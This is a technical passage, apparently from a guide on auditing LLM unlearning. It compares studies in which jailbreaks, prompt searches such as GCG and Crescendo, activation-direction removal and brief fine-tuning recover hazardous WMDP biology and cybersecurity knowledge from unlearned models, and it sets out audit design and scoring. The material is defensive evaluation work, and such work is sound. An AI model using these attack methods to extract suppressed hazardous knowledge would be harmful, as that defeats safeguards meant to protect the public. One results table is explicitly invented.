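Different unlearning methods are vulnerable to different attacks. Hindi filler recovered answers from ELM models but not from RMU, which was more vulnerable to changes in its activations. *BLADE* held up better against prompts than against retraining. The result of a single attack therefore depends partly on whether it suits the unlearning method. Testers can reduce this problem by running an attack battery, a fixed collection of different attacks, on the same unlearned model.

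### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared the tests used in 17 earlier papers. Almost all the papers tested forgetting and general ability, but none used more than two of the eight further tests the team considered, and none used jailbreaks or other languages. The team then ran all eight on the "Who's Harry Potter" model, a version of Llama 2.

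Four of the tests and two further checks use Familiarity, a score from the model's creators. GPT-4 reads short continuations of Harry Potter prompts and gives each a 1 if it contains a detail unique to the books that wasn't in the prompt, 0.2 if it contains only typical fantasy themes, and 0 otherwise. The unlearned model averaged 0.09, 77 per cent below the original model's average.

| Test | What the researchers did | Result for the unlearned model |
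|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian | Familiarity stayed below the original's |
| Jailbreaks | Used two prompts that urged the model to recall the books | Modest rise in Familiarity |
| Context | Added the opening lines of the first book, or a summary of the series | Rise in Familiarity |
| Retraining | Fine-tuned on 800 or 8,000 sentences from the first three books | 8,000 sentences brought Familiarity close to that of the original before retraining |
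| Trivia | Asked short-answer and two-option questions | Better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two options |
| Probes | Trained probes on each layer's activations | Supervised probes matched the original on easy questions and fell slightly behind on hard ones |
| Simple instruction | Told both models to act as if they didn't know the books | The original's Familiarity fell, but not to the unlearned model's level |
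| Side effects | Measured Familiarity with five related subjects | Clear losses on English mythology and the making of the films |

Changing the task closed more of the gap than any of the prompts did. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the Familiarity metric is unusually favorable to this unlearning method, because it gives higher scores for terms from the books, which the method trained the model to avoid. The model can answer a two-option question with just an A or a B, without using those terms. An audit should therefore vary the answer format as well as the attack.

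The context and retraining results are weaker evidence of retained knowledge. The summaries named Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort, so a model could have copied those names, and retraining on three of the books may have taught it some details again. The study had no reference model to show how much the summaries and books contributed. The Spanish and Russian results are hard to interpret because the original model also performed poorly in both languages.

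### Attacks on the prompt and attacks on the model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks that alter a model can reveal its vulnerability to prompts that nobody has found yet. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions of the model during unlearning with each. They added one public model, for a total of 65 models to attack.

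Five attacks changed only the input: GCG and a similar gradient-guided search called AutoPrompt, a search guided by how probable the text is (BEAST), prompts written and revised by a second language model (PAIR), and one handwritten prompt. Each had to produce text that worked across all questions, so that it couldn't force a particular answer. Six tampering attacks changed the model's internals by disturbing the input embeddings or a middle layer's activations, removing 15 per cent of the weights, or fine-tuning the model in one of three ways. An earlier workshop version, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, had five attacks of each type.

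The researchers selected the best version from each method with an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means accuracy at chance on the hazardous questions with no other damage. The other columns give accuracy on WMDP biology.

| Model | Plain question (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Unlearning score |
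|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |

RR looks excellent if the audit includes only prompts, since the best of the five prompts raised its score by two points. Tampering raised its score by 40 points. TAR was the only method that resisted fine-tuning, but the TAR model could barely write fluent text.

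Some of the fine-tuning used the forget set itself, so those runs may have retaught the model some answers. A run that took one training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology provides cleaner evidence. It raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is very hard to explain unless the models had kept the knowledge. The paper's headline claim is that 16 steps are enough to undo unlearning, but its settings also include runs of 25 and 50 steps, so some of the highest scores may have taken more than 16.

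Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with the input attacks on every model to see whether fine-tuning could reveal vulnerability to unknown prompts. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. They then tested a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the team members affiliated with the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

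Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative but loose estimate, which usually makes the model look more vulnerable than it is. Seven of the eight methods end up between 57 and 71 per cent after tampering, whatever their resistance to prompts. RMU does better than RR after tampering but worse under input attacks, so someone who needs to know which hosted model is safer can't rely on the tampering results.

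Milder tampering was more useful for predicting the results of input attacks. The gains from pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and disturbing the embeddings or activations tended to correlate with the gains from input attacks. When a statistical model used four attacks, adding tampering results raised the correlation between its predictions and the results of the worst input attack from 0.77 to 0.83. However, all 65 models descend from one Llama model, and most are snapshots from the same few training runs, so these figures may not carry over to other models.

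### WMDP++

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) turned the WMDP test into a set of tests called WMDP++. They ran it on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO or OrthoGrad. OrthoGrad adjusts each forgetting step so that it interferes less with the retain set.

The audit uses three families of jailbreak. One is Łucki and colleagues' enhanced, activation-matching version of GCG. The Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA) adds an invented conversation in which the model has already agreed to comply. Crescendo approaches the question gradually over several turns. The main metric, Max-JB, is the highest accuracy any of the three achieves.

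The table gives the biology results. "Boundary" questions are safe questions on neighbouring topics.

| Model | Plain question (%) | GCG (%) | DIA (%) | Crescendo (%) | Boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1 | – | – | – | 100 |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26 |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 25.0 | 48 |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 36 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 29 |
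| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 38 |
| Zephyr, original | 65.9 | – | – | – | 98 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 47 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 | 28 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 26 |
| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 33.5 | 67 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 36 |

On Llama, RMU and SimNPO score about one point apart on plain questions, but under attack RMU reaches 28 per cent and SimNPO 60. Diamant and colleagues conclude that RMU erases knowledge more robustly, but the last column suggests that general damage to the model may explain the lower score. The RMU model got only 26 of the 100 safe questions right, and its score on the general exam MMLU fell from 60 to 40 per cent. A model this damaged would do badly under most attacks whether or not it had kept the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues recovered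 far more knowledge from RMU, partly with attacks that WMDP++ leaves out.

### What the examples in the prompt did

Diamant and colleagues also put solved questions before the test question. They drew these from the hazardous test itself, the boundary questions, or school and college biology. For most models, accuracy on the hazardous questions stayed near chance or fell to chance.

These low scores look like damage too. On Llama, SimNPO scored exactly 24.67 per cent with examples from all three sources, and RMU scored the same with two of them. Each of those scores is 314 of the 1,273 questions, which is what we would expect if the model was picking the same letter every time. Four of the five Llama models also dropped to exactly 25 out of 100 on the boundary questions when examples came first. SimNPO scored 24.67 per cent again under both DIA and Crescendo, so those conversations may have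 broken the model's ability to answer rather than failed to draw out the knowledge. This weakens Diamant and colleagues' suggestion that models are relatively safe from attackers without full access.

ELM on Zephyr was the main exception. Examples from the hazardous test raised its accuracy from 27 to 40 per cent, boundary examples raised it to 47, and ordinary school and college biology raised it to 56. The examples furthest from the test recovered the most, so the prompts are unlikely to have supplied the answers. Boundary examples also raised the model's score on other boundary questions from 28 to 93 per cent. Crescendo beat GCG on this model as well, even though Crescendo needs no access to the weights. The example prompts and Crescendo both put a lot of text before the question, as the Hindi filler did, which may be enough to weaken ELM's suppression. The Llama version of ELM gained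 at most six points from the examples.

Max-JB can understate how much knowledge a model retains because it covers only the three jailbreaks. It gives 41.4 per cent for SimNPO on Zephyr, although the model gets 45.6 per cent right when asked directly. A worst-case score should never be lower than the score on direct questions, and including the direct questions among the attacks would prevent this.

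Diamant and colleagues also tried PAIR, but dropped it because the attacking model revealed answers in its prompts. At first it sometimes stated the answer outright, which they could detect. The harder problem was that it added a relevant remark before the question, which pointed towards the right option. Che and colleagues avoided most of this risk by having PAIR write one ending for all the questions, which can't easily contain a hint for each.

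### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

The boundary questions cover 25 topics in each subject, with four questions per topic. GPT-5.2 wrote them to resemble the hazardous questions while staying safe. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but only language models checked the biology set.

Boundary questions show damage that a general exam misses. RMU lowered Zephyr's score by about one point on MMLU and three on MMLU's biology questions, but by 51 points on the boundary questions. ELM lowered Llama's score on the cybersecurity boundary questions from 97 to 38 per cent, although its MMLU score fell by only six points.

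The original Llama model got all 100 biology questions right, compared with 75 per cent in school and college biology, so the questions may be easier than their makers intended, and some of the options may give the answer away. A fall of 51 points is still real damage to the model's ability to answer safe questions, whether it lost knowledge of biology or the ability to choose sensibly between options. With only 100 questions, a difference of five or ten points between two methods could easily be chance.

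### Metrics that hold up under attack

A battery also needs a metric whose scores mean roughly the same thing before and after an attack. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested five metrics on TOFU with two models, three sizes of forget set and four unlearning methods. They applied jailbreaks, probing, retraining and random changes to the target text, then calculated the correlation between each metric's scores before and after. An attack usually changes the scores, but a good metric should still rank the models in much the same order.

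Extraction strength held up best. It measures how much of the answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word:

ES = 1 − k/T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model must be given to produce the rest. If an answer has ten tokens and the model must be given the first three, ES is 0.7. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, did worst under retraining and jailbreaks.

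Extraction strength led overall because of its results under retraining and probing. Under jailbreaks, it did about as well as two of the other metrics. Wang and colleagues give retraining less weight because retraining can change the knowledge the metric is supposed to measure.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) provide stronger support because they knew which models had the knowledge. They trained 30 models with the target facts and 30 without, then scored how well each of 12 metrics separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Extraction strength scored 0.92 and ROUGE 0.79. Truth ratio, a TOFU metric, scored 0.95 but was less stable when they retrained the models. Extraction strength ranked first when they combined accuracy with stability under retraining and compression.

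*Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that one mismatch late in the answer can distort ES. Suppose a model correctly names the *Marigold* but always follows the name with a comma where the stored answer has a full stop. No partial answer leads to an exact match, so ES is 0 even though the model has revealed the name. Testers should therefore also check whether the key fact appears, and they need a different score for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP.

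### Planning the audit

Before running anything, auditors should write down the claim under test, the attacker's access, every planned attack and its budget, the scoring method, and the figure that will decide the result. A sensible figure is the highest accuracy across all valid attacks, including the plain question, corrected for the luck involved in taking a maximum. Auditors should also set a test for leaked answers in advance, so that nobody decides which attacks to discard after seeing the results. The report should include failed attacks. Che and colleagues left out many-shot prompts and translation because these consistently failed in their experiments, but translation has worked on other models.

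The next step is to compare the unlearned model, the original and a reference model. All three should answer the plain questions, as well as a general exam and boundary questions to check for damage.

Every attack should then run on all three models. The original model shows whether the attack works and how much it helps a model that has the knowledge. In Che and colleagues' study, the original model gained five points from the best prompt. Diamant and colleagues didn't run their jailbreaks on the original models, so they can't tell how much of any rise came from the prompt being generally helpful. The reference model shows how much the attack supplies. None of the three batteries included one, although the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could fill that role for biology. Asking the boundary questions after each attack's text would also help, because it would reveal a model that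 had collapsed into choosing one letter.

The variety of attacks matters more than their number. Across Che and colleagues' models, the input attacks' success rates correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so a fifth prompt search adds less than a first attempt at retraining. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines five prompt-based audits with one that disturbs activations. A reasonable minimum would be fixed rewordings and languages, related examples in the prompt, a multi-turn conversation, an automatic search, a reading of the activations, and brief retraining on text without the answers. Simple prompts are worth including alongside sophisticated ones. The best of Che and colleagues' five input attacks raised the score of an ELM version of Llama 3 to 38 per cent, whereas Jang and colleagues reached 55 per cent on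 an ELM version of the same base model with a passage of Hindi.

An auditor with access to the weights should fine-tune a copy early. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning took between 1 and 50 steps, while GCG needed thousands of runs of the model. If a single step on harmless text brings the knowledge back, the claim of removal has failed, and the auditor can spend the remaining time testing whether ordinary users could reach that knowledge. Each attack needs a fresh copy of the model, because fine-tuning would contaminate the results of later attacks.

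At least one attack should be adaptive, meaning designed to defeat the particular unlearning method, as when Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to RMU. An audit that compares several methods should include an adaptive attack for each. Diamant and colleagues used the same three layers and settings in their enhanced GCG for all five methods, which may have suited some methods better than others.

Effort should be equal wherever the audit compares results. GCG and AutoPrompt were the strongest input attacks in Che and colleagues' study, but they also had the largest budgets, at up to 25,600 and 12,800 forward passes (single runs of the model), while BEAST had 630. These results don't show whether GCG did better because it is a better attack or because it had more passes. Even equal numbers of passes aren't perfectly fair, since prompts differ in length, so it helps to record the success rate at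 several budgets.

The same principle applies to developers. Dorna and colleagues gave every unlearning method 27 tuning trials. Wang and colleagues went further and equalised the damage, by blending the weights from before and after unlearning:

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Each unlearned model was blended with the original model, using the largest unlearned share, α, that kept about 90 or 95 per cent of the extraction strength on the retained material. For Llama 2 on the 5 per cent TOFU task, gradient ascent had originally reduced extraction strength on the forgotten material to 0, compared with 0.09 for NPO, but it had also wiped out the retained material. After blending, extraction strength on the forgotten material was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO. Blending makes the comparison of methods much fairer, but users won't get the blended model, so an audit of a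 product has to test the released weights.

Finally, the auditor should keep some attacks secret so that the developer can't train the model against them. In Che and colleagues' study, for example, the private attack beat fine-tuning on five models, whereas the five known input attacks had done so on only one. A secret attack loses this advantage once the developer sees it, so auditors will need new ones for later versions of the model.

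## Scoring what an attack recovers

Suppose an attack raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30 to 54 per cent. The attack has undone almost all of the unlearning if the original model scored 55 per cent, but less than half if it scored 90. Auditors therefore need a score that takes the original model's accuracy into account. They also need to know how much of the rise is due to luck or a side effect of the attack.

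### Recovered share

The recovered share is the fraction of the lost accuracy that an attack restores:

recovered share = (accuracy under attack − unlearned accuracy) / (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

For example, the prefix that Łucki and colleagues tuned against RMU raised accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9 to 53.9 per cent, and the original model scored 64.4. The recovered share is

(53.9 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 24.0 / 34.5 ≈ 70 per cent

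An attack that damages the model can push the share below zero. When the same researchers removed directions from every layer of an NPO model, its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell from 32.7 to 23.4 per cent, a share of −94 per cent. Its MMLU score also dropped to about chance, so the result is not evidence that the knowledge was gone. Removing a direction at a single layer left the MMLU score intact and gave a share of 23 per cent.

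Small gains are just as ambiguous. In the relearning attack in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the collapsed models gained at most 1.2 points. Three models that unlearning had barely changed gained at most 0.6 points, because there was almost nothing to recover. The other five gained between 6 and 30 points. If auditors look only at the gain, a method that removed almost nothing seems as resistant as one that destroyed the model. They should therefore publish all three accuracies alongside the share.

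Many published recovery figures are defined differently. The 88 per cent from Deeb and Roger, for example, is a ratio of two accuracies, and a similar ratio for the prefix above (53.9/64.4) would be 84 per cent instead of 70. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recovery rate" for the percentage of questions in a chosen set that the model answers correctly under attack. If that set contains only questions the unlearned model got wrong, lucky guesses can only raise the figure.

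### Chance and sampling error

A guesser gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, but rarely exactly a quarter. With n independent questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For random guessing on the 1,273 four-choice WMDP biology questions, the standard error of the score is √(0.25 × 0.75/1,273), or about 1.2 percentage points. About 95 per cent of guessers' scores will fall within two standard errors of the expected 25 per cent, which is between 22.6 and 27.4 per cent.

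The recovered share is less precise, because calculating it means dividing by the gap between two accuracies. If the errors in the three accuracies were independent, the 70 per cent above would have a standard error of about 5 points. All three come from the same questions, so the real error is probably somewhat smaller. On WMDP cybersecurity, the original model scored only 14.9 points above the RMU model, so the optimised prefix's share of 51 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, even though the test has more questions. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on the biology results for this reason.

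### Picking the best attack inflates the score

If an auditor tries 20 attacks that do nothing, and the model guesses independently each time, the highest score on the biology questions will average 27.3 per cent. With 100 such attacks, it will average 28 per cent. An auditor who reports only the highest score will therefore tend to find a small recovery where there is none.

Choosing the best setting within a single attack also biases the score upward. Łucki and colleagues report the logit lens result for whichever layer did best. For RMU, that was 31.8 per cent, compared with 29.9 for the model's ordinary output, a difference that choosing among 32 layers could produce by chance. Deeb and Roger report the result for the learning rate that did best on the test facts themselves. Their main conclusions still hold, because the recoveries they found are far too large for this bias to explain,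 but it matters when someone claims that a weak attack worked.

The remedy is to split the questions at random, use one half to choose the attack, and report its score on the other. With the 20 useless attacks, the highest scorer would average 28.2 per cent on the first half but 25 per cent on the second. All tuning, including the choice of layer, learning rate and wording, has to use only the first half. Questions about the same fact should go in the same half, or an attack tuned on the first half could pick up answers to questions in the second.

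Scoring on half the questions raises the standard error near chance from 1.2 to 1.7 points, though auditors can regain most of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the process and averaging the two scores. They may also fail to pick the strongest attack.

### When a right letter isn't knowledge

An attack can raise a WMDP score just by making a model better at using clues in the answer options. The correct option is often the longest, and *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" were also usually correct. The small model gemma-2b-it tended to choose them regardless of the other options.

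Shuffling the options removes some of this. The researchers gave gemma-2b-it each question with its options in all 24 orders, and the model got 172 questions right every time, which would almost never happen by guessing. But it got 39 of those 172 right in every order even without the question. Shuffling rules out luck and a bias toward one letter, but it leaves clues in the wording of the options. Auditors can check for these clues by giving the model only the options, or use the 868 biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues kept after such a check.

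Some questions also test knowledge that the forget set never covered. *SHRED* (2026) took the longer words from each correct answer and searched for them in the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. At least one word appeared for 93 per cent of the biology questions but only 46 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model that had completely forgotten those texts might still score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, particularly on cybersecurity.

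An attack may also restore fluency without restoring knowledge, so someone has to read the model's answers to check whether they are correct. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* recovered about 71 per cent of the lost accuracy on biology and 45 per cent on cybersecurity by blocking the direction that RMU adds. But in one published example, the attack only turned gibberish into a fluent wrong answer, on a question the original model had answered correctly. Łucki and colleagues likewise found prefixes that made an RMU model answer confidently but often incorrectly.

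### Six unlearned models and three attacks

One researcher did this for some of the answers that attacks had recovered. The project used six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned on WMDP biology with a different method. The methods were RMU, NPO, GradDiff, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU (variants of RMU and NPO), and IDK-AP, which trains a model to say "I don't know". The original model scored 73.2 per cent.

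The researcher first tested whether the models were simply refusing to answer. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal, so removing it should reveal any knowledge masked by refusal. Only ILU-RMU allowed a clean test. Removing the direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to zero, but its biology score didn't recover, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Removing random directions, or a control direction built in the same way, made no difference either. The other models either had no clean refusal direction or were too damaged to test. IDK-AP no longer refused any of the harmful requests, although the original model refused 98 per cent of them.

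The next attack removed a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts. The last attack trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that can't have taught it any biology. In the table, a dash marks models with no confirmed recovery.

| Method | Biology, unlearned (%) | Direction removed (%) | After mathematics (%) | MMLU before mathematics (%) | MMLU after (%) |
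|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | – | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | – | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |

Removing the direction gave recovered shares of 57 per cent for RMU, 61 for ILU-RMU, 64 for NPO and 19 for IDK-AP. MMLU scores stayed flat, and the control directions again produced no significant recovery. The NPO and IDK-AP figures are each the best of 16 settings, but picking the best would add only about two points by chance. The larger problem with NPO is that the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

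After the mathematics training, RMU's share was 92 per cent. The researcher discounts GradDiff's rise because its MMLU score rose by 30 points at the same time, which is a good reason not to call the rise a specific recovery of biology. But the model had most likely kept much of its biology knowledge and was too damaged to use it, so the rise still counts against any claim of removal.

The researcher then had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out answers to questions they got right only after the attack, and checked whether the reasoning supported the chosen letter. As a control, the researcher did the same for questions the models got right both before and after the attack.

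| Answers | Reasoning supports the letter (%) | Text doesn't support it (%) | Contradictory or incoherent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

Only 40 to 47 per cent of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them, compared with 60 to 63 per cent of the answers that had been correct all along. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the unlearned models rather than the attack. About 7 per cent of the original model's answers were contradictory.

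The samples were small. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 30 answers, and at that size the 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The difference between the two ILU-RMU groups could then easily be due to chance, and even the larger RMU difference is borderline. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which answers came from which group.

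Multiplying RMU's recovered share of 57 per cent by 40 per cent would not give the true recovery. If the model guesses afresh whenever it doesn't know, nearly a third of its newly correct answers would be lucky even if the attack had restored real knowledge. Guesses that were lucky before the attack also turn wrong, so luck cancels out of the recovered share but not out of a list of newly correct answers. The reading test better supports the claim that benchmark scores overstate how useful the recovered model would be to someone who needs an explanation.

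### Damage that looks like resistance

The opposite error is to credit a method with robust forgetting when it has damaged the whole model. The clearest example is the Llama model from which Diamant and colleagues tried to remove cybersecurity knowledge with RMU. It scored 26.6 per cent both on plain questions and under the strongest jailbreak, so the recovered share was zero. But the model could no longer choose the right option on any subject. Its MMLU score fell from 60 per cent to 23, and it answered only 25 of 100 safe boundary questions correctly, compared with 97 for the original.

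A claim of robustness should therefore come with scores for both general and near-topic knowledge. For the near-topic score, *TRIAGE* uses MMLU's virology, college biology and computer security questions. Gradient ascent lost 57 per cent of the original accuracy on those questions and 55 per cent on the hazardous ones. RMU lost 28 per cent on the neighbouring subjects and 48 per cent on the hazardous questions, so it was more selective but still did a lot of harm. Standard benchmarks can also miss losses of harmless knowledge, as Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* when they generated new test cases both near the unlearned content and further away.

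A model can pick answer letters on a multiple-choice test and still write nonsense, so fluency needs a separate check. The usual measure is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. In *TRIAGE*, gradient ascent made perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text about 1,000 times higher. RMU left perplexity on that text unchanged but made it about 100 times higher on safe text from the same field as the hazardous material, so the check has to include text on neighbouring topics. GradDiff's rise on MMLU shows why auditors should repeat these tests after each attack.

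### A model results table

Suppose a developer has unlearned hazardous biology from a model and claims that the knowledge is gone. Auditors try 20 text prompts and choose the one that works best on 636 biology questions. They also briefly retrain a copy of the model on school mathematics. The table gives results on the other 637 biology questions, a general exam, and 400 questions on closely related topics. All the figures are invented.

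| Test | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, plain questions (%) | 68 | 29 | 35 |
| Same, with the chosen prompt (%) | 70 | 36 | 37 |
| Same, after mathematics training (%) | 69 | 58 | 36 |
| General exam (%) | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| General exam, after mathematics training (%) | 60 | 58 | 59 |
| Safe near-topic questions (%) | 74 | 67 | 73 |
| Perplexity on safe near-topic text, relative to the original | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
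| Replies with a valid letter (%) | 99 | 97 | 99 |

There is no sign that the prompt brought out retained knowledge. Its recovered share is 7/39, or 18 per cent, but the reference model, which never learned the material, scores about the same as the unlearned model when given the same prompt. The mathematics training gives a share of 29/39, or 74 per cent, and leaves the unlearned model 22 points above the reference, about eight times the standard error of the difference. The training contained no biology and didn't improve the general exam score, so neither re-teaching nor repair explains the rise. The auditors read 100 newly correct answers and found reasoning that supported 61 of them, compared with 68 of 100 that were correct throughout.

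The developer has suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. It can tell customers of a text-only service that the auditors' 20 prompts recovered no more from the model than from one that never had the knowledge, but it should add that unlearning lowered the model's score on safe biology by seven points. It can't make the same claim to customers who can fine-tune the model, and it shouldn't publish the weights as free of the hazardous knowledge.

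## A worked case: RMU on the WMDP benchmark

The robustness claim for RMU has been tested in public more thoroughly than most. Li and colleagues, who developed the method, reported their own attacks on it and publicly released the unlearned model. In the version of the WMDP paper that introduces RMU, they wrote that "unlearned knowledge cannot be recovered by linear probes or adversarial attacks". By the end of 2024, other researchers had recovered nearly all of the accuracy on biology that the model had lost through unlearning.

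### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, describes a different method, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). The idea was to give the model a novice's level of hazardous knowledge. For each of a list of keywords, the developers ran the original model on two short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice at the subject and one telling it that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gave a vector v, which was supposed to represent not knowing the subject. Training then pushed the activations on forget-set text along this vector by minimising

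‖h_new − (h_old + c·v)‖²

where h_old and h_new are the activations at one layer before and after unlearning, and c sets the strength of the push.

Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and that pushing them in a random direction worked just as well as pushing them towards "novice". The developers therefore dropped the novice and expert prompts and renamed the method RMU, the name Li and colleagues used when they published the paper at a machine learning conference in July 2024. The success of random directions also suggests that the training doesn't replace expert knowledge with a novice's.

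RMU minimises

L = E_forget ‖h_new − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h_new − h_old‖²

where u is a random vector of length 1, which the developer draws once and then keeps fixed. E_forget and E_retain are averages over the two sets of text, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The forget term is smallest when every hazardous text produces the same activation, c·u, whatever the text is about. The retain term is smallest when the activations on harmless text stay as they were.

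On Zephyr, the developers computed both terms at layer 7. They changed only feed-forward weights in layers 5, 6 and 7, so the other 29 layers, and any facts stored in their weights, are unchanged.

The retain set was Wikipedia articles rather than safe biology, because the method worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different. The loss therefore does not specifically protect safe biology. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, which is about chance, while its college biology score fell by only five points.

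A toy example shows what the forget term does. Suppose activations have just two numbers, u points along the first one, and c is 6.5. In the original model, a question about the Orrin Bay ferry gives (0.4, 1.0) and a question about the village pub gives (0.3, −1.0), and later layers use the second number to tell them apart. After unlearning, the activations are (6.5, 0.2) and (6.5, −0.2). The next layer rescales each vector to length 1, which shrinks the second number to about 0.03 and −0.03. Later layers now get nearly the same input for both questions, so the model can't answer either one. But the activations still differ, and if someone deletes the first number, rescaling turns the second into 1 and −1.

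### What the developers tested

The table gives the main results for Zephyr from the two versions of the paper.

| Test | Before CUT | After CUT | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (%) | 65.5 | 29.3 | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP cybersecurity (%) | 42.9 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 58.5 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MT-Bench, a conversation test (score) | 7.33 | 7.20 | 7.33 | 7.10 |

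The "before" scores differ although the model is the same, probably because the questions changed. One breakdown in the paper adds up to 4,157 questions, compared with 3,668 in the published benchmark.

These results were strong for the time. SCRUB, the best of three older methods on biology, only lowered Zephyr's score there to 43.8 per cent and took seven points off its MMLU score. RMU also worked on 122 especially sensitive biology questions that the developers had kept private, where accuracy before and after unlearning was similar to accuracy on the public ones.

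To check whether the knowledge was still in the model, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. In the first version of the paper, they took this as a sign that CUT does more than hide information superficially.

They also tried GCG, the gradient-guided prompt search, on Yi, a larger model with 34 billion weights. They took one question from each domain, reworded it so that the original model refused to answer, and searched for text to add to the end of the prompt that would make the model answer. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the model unlearned with CUT still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. A repeat with RMU had the same result.

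This experiment is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the two prompts were a random sample, two failures would only rule out a success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The developers called the experiment qualitative. The search's success against the original model adds little, because it shows only that the search can overcome a refusal, not that it would work on a model that had kept the knowledge but had noisy activations.

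In one test, RMU's developers unlearned cybersecurity from Mistral, the base model of Zephyr, and then restored the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model on the forget set. The text around this result refers to RMU, but according to the caption it comes from the initial release, which used CUT. Fine-tuning on the forget set may have taught the model some of the answers again, so the result doesn't prove that it had kept them. The developers reported the result as a case outside their threat model.

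### Why the prompt search got nowhere

GCG improves a prompt by swapping tokens. At each position, it uses the gradient to estimate which replacement would do most to make the target answer likelier, and then it tries the most promising ones. An explanation of why this fails on RMU comes from Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. They assume that unlearning has worked well, so that the activation on any hazardous prompt is c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. Since the developer fixed c and u in advance, changing a word in the prompt can only change ε. If J is the attacker's loss, this gives

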